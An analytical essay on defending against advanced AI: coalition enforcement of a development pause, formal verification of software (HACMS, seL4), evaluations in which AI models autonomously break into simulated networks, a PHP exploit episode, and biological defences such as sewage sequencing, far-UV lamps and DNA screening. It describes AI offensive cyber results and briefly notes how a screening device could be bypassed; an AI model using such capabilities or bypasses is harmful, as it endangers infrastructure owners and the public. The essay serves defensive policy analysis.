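A treaty between the United States and China would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Dalrymple's main example requires ten years of restraint. On those figures, the coalition would have to hold back other developers for about eight of those years.

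Scher and colleagues would begin by offering reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If that failed, the coalition would use export controls, visa bans and economic sanctions, and it would disrupt dangerous projects "if needed". Refusing to share a benefit is not coercion, but disabling the data centre of a state that never signed the agreement is coercive prevention, even if every other government approves.

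They reply partly that few states will refuse. They expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every state because of the two countries' influence. That may be true, but a small state that signs to escape sanctions has consented only weakly. It would also be joining an agreement governed by an executive council whose first members are the United States and China.

Supporters can argue more directly that a holdout building superintelligence endangers billions of people who haven't consented either. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction wholly out of line with the risks that governments accept from nuclear power. If the estimate is right, it is a powerful argument for stopping the project by coercion, but the holdout still wouldn't have agreed to stop. The holdout may think the true figure is 0.1%, and the coalition would be judging its own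 case. Karnofsky points out that the United States already watches foreign nuclear programmes without permission and may respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or military force. He suggests that governments might treat AI the same way if the danger became urgent, though they might have to act on limited information. Countries subjected to such enforcement have seldom regarded it as consensual.

Bengio's answer involves less force. He proposes defensive laboratories because some people will ignore the rules, and the laboratories would protect the public without having to shut down every offender. How well they do so depends on their technology, which might be good enough against a small project but may not be against a large one with a serious chance of reaching superintelligence. A coalition with strong defences could therefore tolerate a university that secretly trained a model slightly above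 the limit, and reserve sabotage for a data centre with a hundred thousand chips.

The coalition would at least publish its rules, so the holdout, unlike a rival in Critch's scenario, would know how to avoid an attack. But the United States and China would gain a lasting power to decide who may build advanced AI. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more.

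## Can verification secure computer systems faster than attacks improve?

A coalition that overlooks small treaty violations relies on its defences to stop whatever follows. Computer security is a good place to test whether that reliance is justified. Engineers have used proofs to build vehicle software that skilled attackers could not break, and they have recorded how much work the proofs took. But proofs protect very little of the world's software, and during 2026 AI became much better at attacking the rest.

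### What a proof rules out

Many attacks exploit mistakes in how a program handles memory. Suppose a program reserves space for 100 characters and someone sends 150. If the program doesn't check the length, the extra 50 overwrite whatever comes next in memory, and a skilled attacker can choose them so that the computer runs the attacker's instructions. Testers may try thousands of inputs without finding one that does this. A proof of memory safety covers every possible input, so it rules out all such mistakes. A proof of functional correctness is stronger and shows that the program always does what its specification requires.

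Either proof can be relied on only if its assumptions are true. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives an example from compilers, the programs that translate human-written code into machine instructions. The developers of the CompCert compiler proved that its translation preserves the meaning of the code. In 2011 researchers reported finding 325 bugs by feeding random programs to various compilers, including CompCert. CompCert's bugs were either in a part not yet verified or in the developers' model of the hardware. After about six years of processor time, the researchers had not found in its verified middle stages the kind of errors they had found in every other compiler.

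The specification can also leave something out, as the rule about hospitals' power did, and the hardware may leak what the software protects. Spectre, a processor flaw disclosed in 2018, lets an attacker work out secrets from tiny differences in how long the processor takes, even if the program holding them is correct. Security researchers call this kind of leak a side channel.

People can also make a correct program unsafe. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) lists four breaches from a single week. In each, the code ran as written. In one, thieves took $292 million from KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency service, by compromising an outside verifier, which then signed a forged message. In another, Lovable, an app-building service, let any user read other people's projects. A proof might have caught Lovable's mistake, but only if someone had first specified which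 users may read which projects.

### The vehicles nobody could break into

A verified program usually shares its computer with unverified ones, and if one of those takes over the machine, it can tamper with the verified program. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested whether proofs could prevent this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017. The researchers worked on pairs of vehicles, including cars. For aircraft, they developed their methods on a small open-source quadcopter and then applied them to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough for two pilots.

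A red team of professional attackers first spent six weeks trying to hack the original vehicles, with full access to the documents and source code. They found serious flaws in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and then fly the quadcopter themselves.

The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software as about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They wrote much of it in a new language that produces memory-safe code, and proved a few properties of the whole system without proving all of the code functionally correct. For example, they proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that any valid message reaching it would eventually take effect at the motors. The quadcopter lost a little functionality, since GPS navigation was only about 80%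 complete. After 16 months the red team had another six weeks, again with the source code, and failed to get in.

For the next, harder test, the researchers added a second computer running seL4, a verified microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which controls every program's access to memory and hardware). seL4 divided the computer into two compartments, one for the verified code and the other for Linux and an ordinary camera application. The researchers gave the red team administrator's rights inside the Linux compartment, as if it had already broken in. In six weeks, the red team could not get out of the compartment or disrupt the flying. In one test, it attacked from on board during a flight and destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. The helicopter had similar software, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

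By the end of the programme the helicopter also had a verified geofence, a monitor that stops it from leaving a permitted area. The geofence worked even when a disloyal maintenance worker had loaded malware or the camera had arrived already infected.

HACMS is the best evidence that hardening by proof works. It also suggests that engineers don't have to verify everything, provided that a verified core keeps the unverified parts separate. The published account comes from an insider, since Fisher led the programme (ARIA later chose her as its chief executive), but the red team had every reason to break in and had done so easily before. However, the red team could not tamper with the hardware, which the researchers assumed to be correct, and the proofs did not cover radio jamming. Also, no red team at the time had AI that could find flaws experts had missed for decades.

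### What the proofs cost

According to Fisher and colleagues, seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, which took two person-years to design and write. Proving it correct took eleven more. If a person-year is 1,760 working hours, this is almost two hours of proof work for every line. ARIA's call for proposals gives a broader total of about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines, or five hours a line. Other verified systems were smaller, and the ratio of proof to code varied widely:

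| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof per line of code | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 | 480,000 | 48 | 13 person-years, including the code |
| CertiKOS, which runs several operating systems on one machine | 2,000 | 18,500 | 9 | 1 person-year |
| SHA-256/HMAC cryptographic functions | 407 | 14,400 | 35 | Not reported |
| RockSalt, which confines untrusted code in a browser | 100 | 10,000 | 100 | Under 2 person-years |

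The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines of code. If verifying it took as much work per line as seL4 did, the proof alone would take about 33,000 person-years. A 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. Linux would probably take more work per line than seL4, because Fisher and colleagues found existing code harder to verify than code that engineers write together with its proof.

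Most companies therefore do not use verification. *Is AI the Catalyst for Practical Software Verification?* (2025) finds that few technology companies other than AWS and MongoDB actively use it. In June 2025, eight years after HACMS ended, DARPA was still trying to persuade defence companies to adopt its methods and was offering them seed funding. *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques* (Daigle, 2025) quotes the agency's deputy director telling them that this was "the last day of the cyber-vulnerability era".

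AI could make proofs much easier to produce, because it can search for them quickly and a small checking program will reject any that are wrong. A 2025 benchmark tested ordinary language models on 12,504 specifications, each of which required code and a proof that the code met the specification. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Ammann also describes a 2026 project in which engineers used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library in almost every computer, in Lean. They proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original data.

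These success rates don't translate directly into hours per line, but they suggest how much work AI might save. If AI could prove 82% of seL4 without human effort, and people proved the rest at the old rate, the eleven person-years would fall to two. With a success rate of 27%, they would fall only to eight. Both figures are optimistic. The parts AI fails to prove will tend to be the hardest, and a microkernel's parts depend on one another, unlike the benchmark's separate tasks. The benchmark also supplied the specifications, whereas specifying what a correct microkernel should do was a large part of the work on seL4.

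ARIA's schedule for its cybersecurity teams sets a more practical standard. A team of two to four people has six weeks to build and verify a component, with an average computing budget of up to £200,000. An independent red team, which can follow all the work, then spends a week trying to break the component. At seL4's rate, four people could verify fewer than 500 lines of code in six weeks, which is about half a person-year of work. They would have to be about twenty times as productive to verify something of seL4's size in one round. On 29 October 2026, ARIA published an article titled *Can AI help us prove software is secure?*, a question that is still open for software of that size. Galois, which also worked on HACMS, is building a benchmark with ARIA's funding to find out where AI fails at reasoning about code.

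### Finding flaws and proving there are none

AI has made more progress at finding and repairing individual flaws. For the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, DARPA planted flaws in widely used open-source software, and seven teams entered systems to find and patch them without human help. The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (early reports put the number at 70) and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted. By comparison, proving one line of seL4 would have cost more than $152 if proof engineers earned $100 an hour.

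Cheap repairs are well worth having, but they can't show that no flaws remain. DARPA could count the nine planted flaws that were missed because it had planted them itself, but nobody knows how many real ones were missed too. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are famous for checking their code. Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could have used the flaw to crash it. A sound proof of memory safety, by contrast, ensures that the program has no memory flaws for a more capable model to find.

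### How fast the attackers are improving

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI models' cyber skill by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. It estimated, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, which means the length grows almost sixfold each year rather than almost threefold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI can't tell by how much, because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview succeeded every time at all six tasks of eight hours or more.

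AISI also builds simulated networks, called ranges, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of them, The Last Ones, is a small company network with no active defences, and taking it over requires 32 steps. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. By May a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10. The newer version also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a range that no earlier model had completed.

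In September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The security company Irregular also tested the model, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". Both assessments may be right, since "hardened" has no fixed meaning.

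AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, is much harder than The Last Ones. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate networks for offices, administrators and researchers, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on each machine. The designers did not deliberately leave a way in. They spent five months on it, and two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run for GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

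The test favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects passwords, and no security staff were watching the network. Detection may still be valuable, because Irregular found GPT-6 Astra hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading it (52% against 51%). The builders had also misconfigured a router, which let the models pretend to be inside the network from the start. This mistake supports caution about proofs. It got through even though a security company had helped to build the range and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped to review its design. A proof about the router's software would not have caught an error in its settings.

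Zero Energy ran ordinary commercial software. The result therefore suggests that careful configuration is no longer enough against the best models, but it provides little evidence of how they would fare against verified code.

### When both sides invest more

Defenders can use the same AI as attackers to search for flaws. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe use simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks to show that when both sides invest more, the attacker benefits if investment is low and the defender benefits if it is already high. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

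A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows why this happens with software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability x, independently of each other, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

100 × x × (1 − x)

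If x is 10%, the attacker has about 9 usable flaws. At 50% the attacker has 25, because it finds many more flaws and the defender still misses half of them. At 90% the attacker has 9 again, and if both sides found every flaw it would have none. The table also shows the attacker's chance of having at least one usable flaw, and the number of usable flaws on a typical computer if only 80% of repairs reach it.

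| Chance of finding each flaw | Usable flaws | Chance of at least one | Usable flaws if 80% of repairs arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Almost 100% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | Almost 100% | 25 |
| 99% | 1 | 63% | 21 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 9.5% | 20 |

An attacker often needs only one flaw, so the defender gains the advantage late. Even when both sides find 90% of the flaws, the attacker almost certainly has one to use. Proofs can give the defender the advantage sooner. If a proof had removed a type of flaw that accounted for 90 of the 100, the attacker's chance of having at least one to use when both sides find 99% of the flaws would fall from 63% to about 9.5%.

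The independence assumption is probably too pessimistic for defenders. If both sides use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and a defender who searches first can repair them in time. On the other hand, the model treats the program as finished, while in practice programmers keep adding code, now often with AI's help, and introduce new flaws as they do.

The last column is more worrying, because better searching can't reduce the number below 20. If a fifth of repairs never arrive, the world stays well short of the point where heavy investment makes the defender safe.

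### Repairs that never arrive

In October 2026, website operators had to deal with two flaws in PHP that let attackers take over a web server without a password. About 70% of sites use this programming language. PHP's developers had known of the underlying weaknesses since at least 2024. The PHP Foundation, which funds work on the language, blamed the delay on its security team's way of making decisions and a lack of resources, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026). People had judged the weaknesses too complicated to exploit. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that a researcher told WIRED an attacker could not have used them, "at least, not a human one".

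In August the security company Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol and its own expertise to work out how to exploit the PHP flaws. PHP's developers kept the matter private while they prepared a repair, but someone leaked the details a day before the repair's release on 21 October, according to Khaleej Times' *Websites go dark as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes and later millions. Governments took sites offline, including 32 services in Britain. By 24 October the PHP Foundation had seen no successful attack, though Amazon's security researchers described broad exploitation.

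Many sites could not install the official patches, which at first covered only PHP 8.2 and later. Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world's websites* reported that 27% of PHP sites still ran version 7 and a further 7.7%, or about 5% of all websites, ran version 5. Developers then began adapting the patches for some older versions, but more than 800,000 internet hosts ran versions too old to ever get one. Two days after the official patches came out, PHP's developers announced another flaw that affected even fully patched sites.

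The Indian Express' *PHP security alert* (2026) attributes both of the original flaws to mishandled memory, so a proof of memory safety might have prevented them. But a verified PHP would have been a new version, and the owner of a site that still runs version 5 would probably not have installed it. Verification can reduce the number of updates an operator needs, but only after the operator replaces the old software.

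Delay also becomes more dangerous as AI finds more flaws. The average number of known but unrepaired flaws on a computer equals the rate at which they are discovered multiplied by the time taken to repair them. With twelve serious flaws a year and a delay of 30 days, an operator has about one open flaw at any time. AFP reported in the Khaleej Times article that the number of flaws found in 2026 was on course to be roughly double the previous year's record. An operator whose software follows that trend has to install repairs within 15 days to keep the average at about one.

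After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC advised organisations to repair flaws within hours and take offline any old system that they cannot scan, patch or monitor. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, acknowledged that none of this was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The advice suits a bank, but a small water company may have no security staff, and it can't switch off a pump controller just because the manufacturer has stopped supporting it. The British government's plans in October included AI tools to find flaws across critical infrastructure, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. Such tools will find more flaws for the water company to repair but won't provide the staff to repair them.

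Cloudflare's response to the PHP flaws suggests a better approach for these operators. It had a filter against the attacks running about nine hours before the public announcement, even for customers who paid nothing, and those customers did not have to update their own servers first. A verified firewall in front of an old plant could work in a similar way, protecting equipment that nobody will ever patch. This is a strong reason to begin with components that operators can add to the edge of an existing network, which Ammann counts among the most promising targets for ARIA's teams. A firewall won't stop malware that arrives on a USB stick, however. (Whether a government may repair machines whose owners do nothing is a question about coercion.)

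### A head start for defenders

AI companies try to give defenders time by letting them use a powerful model before everyone else. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in critical software while access to the model was still restricted. Calif's audit of PHP was part of a similar OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet.

Defenders keep a head start only until attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere. The main danger is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. AISI found that a recent open-weight model trailed the leading models in cyber skill by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

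The PHP repair was released about two and a half months after Calif's discovery. A head start of 4 to 7 months would have left operators between six weeks and four and a half months to install it, which is probably enough for a large hosting company. But Steve Kerrison, a cybersecurity lecturer quoted in Yeni Şafak's *AI exposes critical PHP flaws, sparking global website shutdowns*, warned that smaller sites could remain exposed for months. The leak also shows that defenders may get less time than they planned for. Early access also helps the makers of well-known software more than it helps a hospital with an obscure program that no invited researcher has examined.

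A few months is far too short to verify a large system, but once code is verified, defenders don't need a new head start with every model. Better models will still help attackers find mistakes in whatever the proof doesn't cover, so ARIA wants to extend proofs from source code down to the processor. This will be slow, because manufacturers usually describe what a processor's instructions do in hundreds of pages of prose, which engineers must turn into mathematics before they can prove anything.

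Verification therefore has to reach the most important systems before capable attackers do, but it doesn't have to improve as fast as attacks. ARIA's cybersecurity projects run until November 2027. If Haigh is right, anyone will be able to download a model with Astra's skills by then. Operators will also still have to install what the project teams have built.

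## How far biological defence can be built and verified

A company can send the same repair to a million computers overnight. A vaccine is the nearest equivalent for people, but each person has to accept it, receive it and then wait for their immune system to respond. Doctors also can't replace a human body with one that is easier to verify, as engineers can with an old program. Nobody has a complete description of a human body, or even of one cell, from which to prove that it will resist a given germ. An epidemic is even harder to model because it also depends on whether frightened people stay at home.

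Biology does favour defenders in one way. A computer with a single overlooked flaw may fall to the first attacker who finds it, but a defence against an epidemic can let many infections through and still succeed. An outbreak dies out once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would otherwise infect R others, defenders must prevent more than this share of infections:

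1 − 1/R

When R is 3, defences must prevent more than two thirds of infections to end an outbreak. When R is 15, roughly the figure for measles among people with no immunity, the threshold is 93%. The effects of partial defences multiply. If cleaner air prevents 60% of infections and masks prevent half of the rest, a fifth remain. That lowers an R of 3 to 0.6, which ends the outbreak, but it lowers an R of 15 only to 3, so the outbreak keeps growing.

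### Detecting an outbreak and slowing it

The biologist Kevin Esvelt, in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), planned for a future in which thousands of people could each start a pandemic, or several at once. He proposed first monitoring sewage with sequencing machines, which can read all the genetic material in a sample without anyone choosing in advance what to look for. A new pandemic germ would show up as genetic fragments whose share of the samples grows exponentially, or that appear at several airports at about the same time. This should work even for an infection like HIV, which can spread for years before many people fall ill.

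Esvelt estimated that monitoring all 328 American ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, or about $3 million each. A basic worldwide network at major airports might cost tens of millions of dollars. An alarm helps only if people act on it, but an earlier one gives them more time. If infections double every three days, an alarm that comes 15 days earlier lets the response begin when one thirty-second as many people are infected.

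Vaccines are unlikely to arrive soon enough to stop the first wave. Scientists can design one within a day of sequencing a virus, but they must then test, manufacture and distribute it. The United States and the other G7 countries have aimed to get a vaccine ready in 100 days. Esvelt points out that the omicron variant of Covid-19 had infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe 100 days after scientists sequenced it. If infections doubled every three days and nothing slowed them, one infection would become more than eight billion in 99 days. Vaccines may also fail against some viruses, as every HIV vaccine has so far.

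But if other measures stretched the doubling time to ten days, one infection would become only about a thousand in 100 days, and a vaccine could still save almost everyone. This is a good reason to pay for both kinds of defence. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, by Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, likewise calls for rapid research into cures alongside protective equipment and healthier buildings.

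Esvelt proposes comfortable battery-powered respirators that blow filtered air into a mask. He estimates that someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to as many as 10,000 infectious units of the virus, of which a respirator in perfect condition would let through between one and six. Even that few might infect the wearer, so he would add small ultraviolet lamps to sterilise the air. Nobody had developed suitable equipment when he wrote, though he thought doing so required no fundamental advance.

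The respirators would go first to the workers a country needs to keep running. In the United States, workers in food, water, energy and policing make up 4.6% of the population, and adding healthcare and critical manufacturing brings the total to just over 10%. Esvelt estimated that stockpiling and delivering enough respirators for a seventh of the population would cost under $300 per person. If he meant per worker equipped, a country of 70 million could equip 10 million workers for under $3 billion. This wouldn't stop an outbreak among everyone else, but they would still have food, water and power.

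### Cleaner air

Better ventilation reduces infection without anyone having to wear anything. Airliners replace their cabin air more than 20 times an hour, but doing the same in an office is expensive and often noisy. Esvelt had higher hopes for far-ultraviolet light, with wavelengths of about 200 to 230 nanometres. It kills germs in the air and on surfaces but barely penetrates the outer layer of the skin or eyes. A dose of 1 to 2 millijoules per square centimetre kills about 90% of the germs.

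The lamps' usefulness depends on how much light people can safely receive. In 2022 an American body of workplace hygienists allowed a daily dose of 478 millijoules per square centimetre on the skin, while the main international body allowed only 23. Spread over eight hours, the American limit permits about 1 millijoule a minute, enough to remove 90% of germs every minute or two. In a room with well-mixed air, this is equivalent to replacing the air 70 to 140 times an hour. The international limit permits the equivalent of only three to seven replacements an hour, far fewer than in an airliner. Esvelt thought the evidence supported higher limits but wanted many more safety studies first.

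Even lamps run at the American limit would give little protection to two people talking face to face, because one may breathe in what the other breathes out within about a second. Removing 90% of germs in that time would take about 60 times the permitted intensity. Esvelt suggests lamps that brighten only when someone speaks, coughs or sneezes. But he estimates that people speak for about 6,400 seconds a day. If they did half of that speaking under the lamps, their dose would be nearly seven times the American limit, not counting the time they spend listening.

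The lamps were also expensive. Lighting 100 square metres cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year in 2022, or $1,000 to $2,000 per worker if each worker occupies 10 square metres. Infectious disease cost the American economy about $2,000 per worker in 2017, so an employer would break even only if the lamps prevented at least half of that loss. Lamps at work can't prevent the many infections people catch at home. Esvelt's expectation that employers will pay for the lamps is therefore reasonable only if the lamps become much cheaper. He hoped that LEDs would replace them, but LEDs at these wavelengths had to become at least 50 times more efficient to compete. No one had yet tested how far the light reduces infections among people.

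### What a proof could cover

Verified AI could help with each of these defences and with the programs that screen synthetic DNA orders. The table gives a plausible proof for each.

| Defence | What a proof could establish | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing | The program flags any fragment whose share grows faster than a chosen rate for a chosen number of days | Whether infected people release enough of the germ into sewage, and whether officials act on the alarm |
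| Protective equipment | A delivery plan supplies every depot within three days, even if any two warehouses burn down | Whether workers come to work and wear the equipment properly |
| Far-ultraviolet light | The controller never lets the dose exceed the limit anywhere people may stand | Whether the limit is safe over decades, and how many infections the light prevents |
| Vaccines | The factory's controller keeps every batch within the required temperature range | Whether the vaccine protects people, and whether they accept it |
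| DNA screening | The program refuses every order that matches its list of dangerous sequences | Whether the list is complete |

These proofs would be useful, but they depend on details of the world model. For example, a lamp controller might be verified using a model in which nobody's head is more than two metres above the floor. An electrician on a ladder would then receive more light than the proven limit. A sensor that dims the lamp when someone comes too close would prevent this, but only if someone had anticipated the problem.

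Verification adds less here than to software because the uncertainties in the last column are mostly larger, and only trials and experience can reduce them. A hospital with good respirators and no proofs would be far safer than one with a perfectly verified delivery plan and no respirators. Verification would help DNA screening most, because much of the work is ordinary computation and the program faces deliberate attempts to deceive it. Esvelt thought secure screening could cut unauthorised access more than a hundredfold if every supplier used it (how far governments should compel suppliers to do so is a separate question).

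### Dickson's critique and the reply

Dalrymple and colleagues hoped to go further than checking orders against a list. One example is an AI "bioengineering agent" that would verify that any given sequence's risk of harmful applications was below a conservative bound. Its world model would describe how molecular structures cause disease.

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that nobody could build such a model in the near term, and that the same was true of most AI threats people worry about. He wrote that proofs apply to symbols, and that people have no complete set of symbolic rules describing the physical world. Engineers formally checked the computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this proved nothing about the landing. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions.

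Biological defence is much harder to verify. Dickson thought that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating it inside a complete human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulation would need accurate starting data about the body. Google's map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but to help with models and measurements only once it was already dangerous. He also asked how a buyer could know that a machine matched the one described in the proof, with no hidden changes to its circuits.

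*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, evidently written by Nora Ammann before she took over ARIA's programme, calls this one of the two most substantive critiques. Its main answer is that a model can be sound without being exact. To guarantee that a room stays below 50 degrees, a model doesn't have to predict the temperature, as long as it never rules out a temperature that could occur. The monitoring and backup controller in the gatekeeper plan might catch what such a model leaves out.

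Ammann applies this idea to viruses. She argues that we could show a virus can't infect a person without simulating the whole body. It would be enough to check each protein the virus makes against each protein on the surface of human cells, and show that no pair lets the virus in. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which also have to enter cells, but it wouldn't approve a dangerous virus.

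This is a clever way to make the problem smaller, and Dickson's demand for a complete simulation does seem too strong. But the test is safe only if it never misses a real route into a cell. Suppose a virus makes 20 proteins and human cells display 3,000, which gives 60,000 pairs. If the model had a one-in-a-million chance of missing a route for each pair, the chance of missing at least one could be as high as 6%. The test also doesn't cover toxins or germs that attack crops. Zac Hatfield-Dodds said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proposals to model biology in this way would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

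Ammann admits that her larger plan, which she calls a "civilisational immune system", is too hard at present. Scientists would identify every DNA fragment that might help a germ enter cells and prepare an antibody against each one. Suppliers would refuse to make any fragment for which no antibody could be found. Sequencing would be used to monitor for the others, and clinics would produce the right antibody when a fragment appeared. Unlike Critch's AI immune system, the plan has no weapons, but it would still rely on suppliers to refuse orders.

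A simpler proposal doesn't require predicting harm. Steve Omohundro, who helped write Dalrymple and colleagues' paper, explained in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that he and the physicist Max Tegmark had meant something more modest in an earlier paper. A safety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and a verified gatekeeper would stop the machine from making anything else. This is much closer to what engineers can prove, but it would hinder researchers, who constantly need sequences that nobody has made before. A stretch of only 50 DNA letters has about 10³⁰ possible forms, so no board could examine more than a tiny fraction in advance. A list of forbidden sequences would interfere less with research, but it would let through any dangerous sequence the board hadn't recognised.

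Dickson's critique therefore seems right about predicting harm from a sequence, which the joint paper did propose to do. It is much weaker against a delivery plan, a lamp controller or a program that compares orders with a list. Similarly, Ammann thinks the approach suits supply chains and electricity grids, which people understand well, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

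Hatfield-Dodds replied that advocates use these modest cases to show that proofs are feasible, but talk about powerful AI when they explain why proofs matter. The complaint is fair, because a verified lamp controller is weak evidence that anyone could verify a superintelligence. He also argued that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This is less convincing, because monitoring is how operators find out that the model no longer fits the world.

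Dickson's question about the machine on the bench applies even to the modest uses. A laboratory could install a verified screening program in its DNA synthesiser and then bypass it with a few wires. Ammann would tie the proof to a particular device with cryptography and use hardware that reveals tampering. Both would help, but inspectors would still have to check the machines occasionally.

### What AI adds to the threat

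These defences are more urgent if AI lets more people make dangerous germs. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues reported a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices, some of whom could use mid-2025 AI models while the rest could not. On the main measure, 5.2% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without.

These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, which is too few successes to measure modest effects well. A conventional 95% interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, so AI could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The result is still good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers.

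Developers' own assessments of newer models are more worrying. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic judged that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. But it concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons.

The two findings are compatible, because they concern different models and different users. The trial tested beginners, while Esvelt estimated that about 30,000 people with doctorates already had the skills to follow the simplest methods for assembling a virus. A small improvement in these people's abilities might matter more than a large one among novices. Anthropic's finding does concern capable users, but it is a developer's judgement of its own product, and whether a model crosses a threshold doesn't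 measure how likely an attack is. No comparable laboratory trial seems to have tested novices with 2026 models. Neither finding measures how well the world's defences would cope if somebody did succeed.

### Mirror bacteria

In one case, biologists concluded that they should not rely on defence at all. Many biological molecules can take left-handed or right-handed forms, and living things consistently use one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and doing so would probably take at least a decade. In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and colleagues, some of whom had worked towards mirror life, warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might escape most of the immune defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would probably not recognise it either.

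Adamala and colleagues thought that some drugs might work against mirror bacteria, and that filters and ultraviolet light should stop them as well as any other bacteria, but nobody can install filters or lamps across forests and fields. Mirror bacteria could spread through the soil and kill crops and wild plants even if people in protected buildings survived. Adamala and colleagues therefore asked scientists not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines.

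Scientists who work hard on defences can thus still conclude that some things are too dangerous to build, and they can do so before anyone has built them, by comparing the likely harm with the protection available. The same reasoning would apply to a superintelligence if, as Yudkowsky expects, it could always find a route that defenders had left open. The request also left the useful and less dangerous work alone, much as Scher and colleagues would leave existing AI in use while halting the development of superintelligence.

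The comparison is a weaker guide to what AI developers will agree to. Giving up mirror bacteria sacrifices very little, since no industry depends on them and few laboratories could hope to make one. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and many of their researchers expect enormous benefits from more capable systems. People also agree less about the danger of AI. Biologists can study how immune systems recognise ordinary bacteria and work out what they would miss in mirror bacteria, but nobody can yet examine a superintelligence or the defences it would face. Mirror life therefore supports the principle of not building what one can't defend against, but it leaves open whether anyone could defend against superintelligence.

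Adamala and colleagues also could not enforce their request. If a laboratory or a government went ahead anyway, everyone else would have to decide whether to stop it.

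## Where defensive measures become coercive

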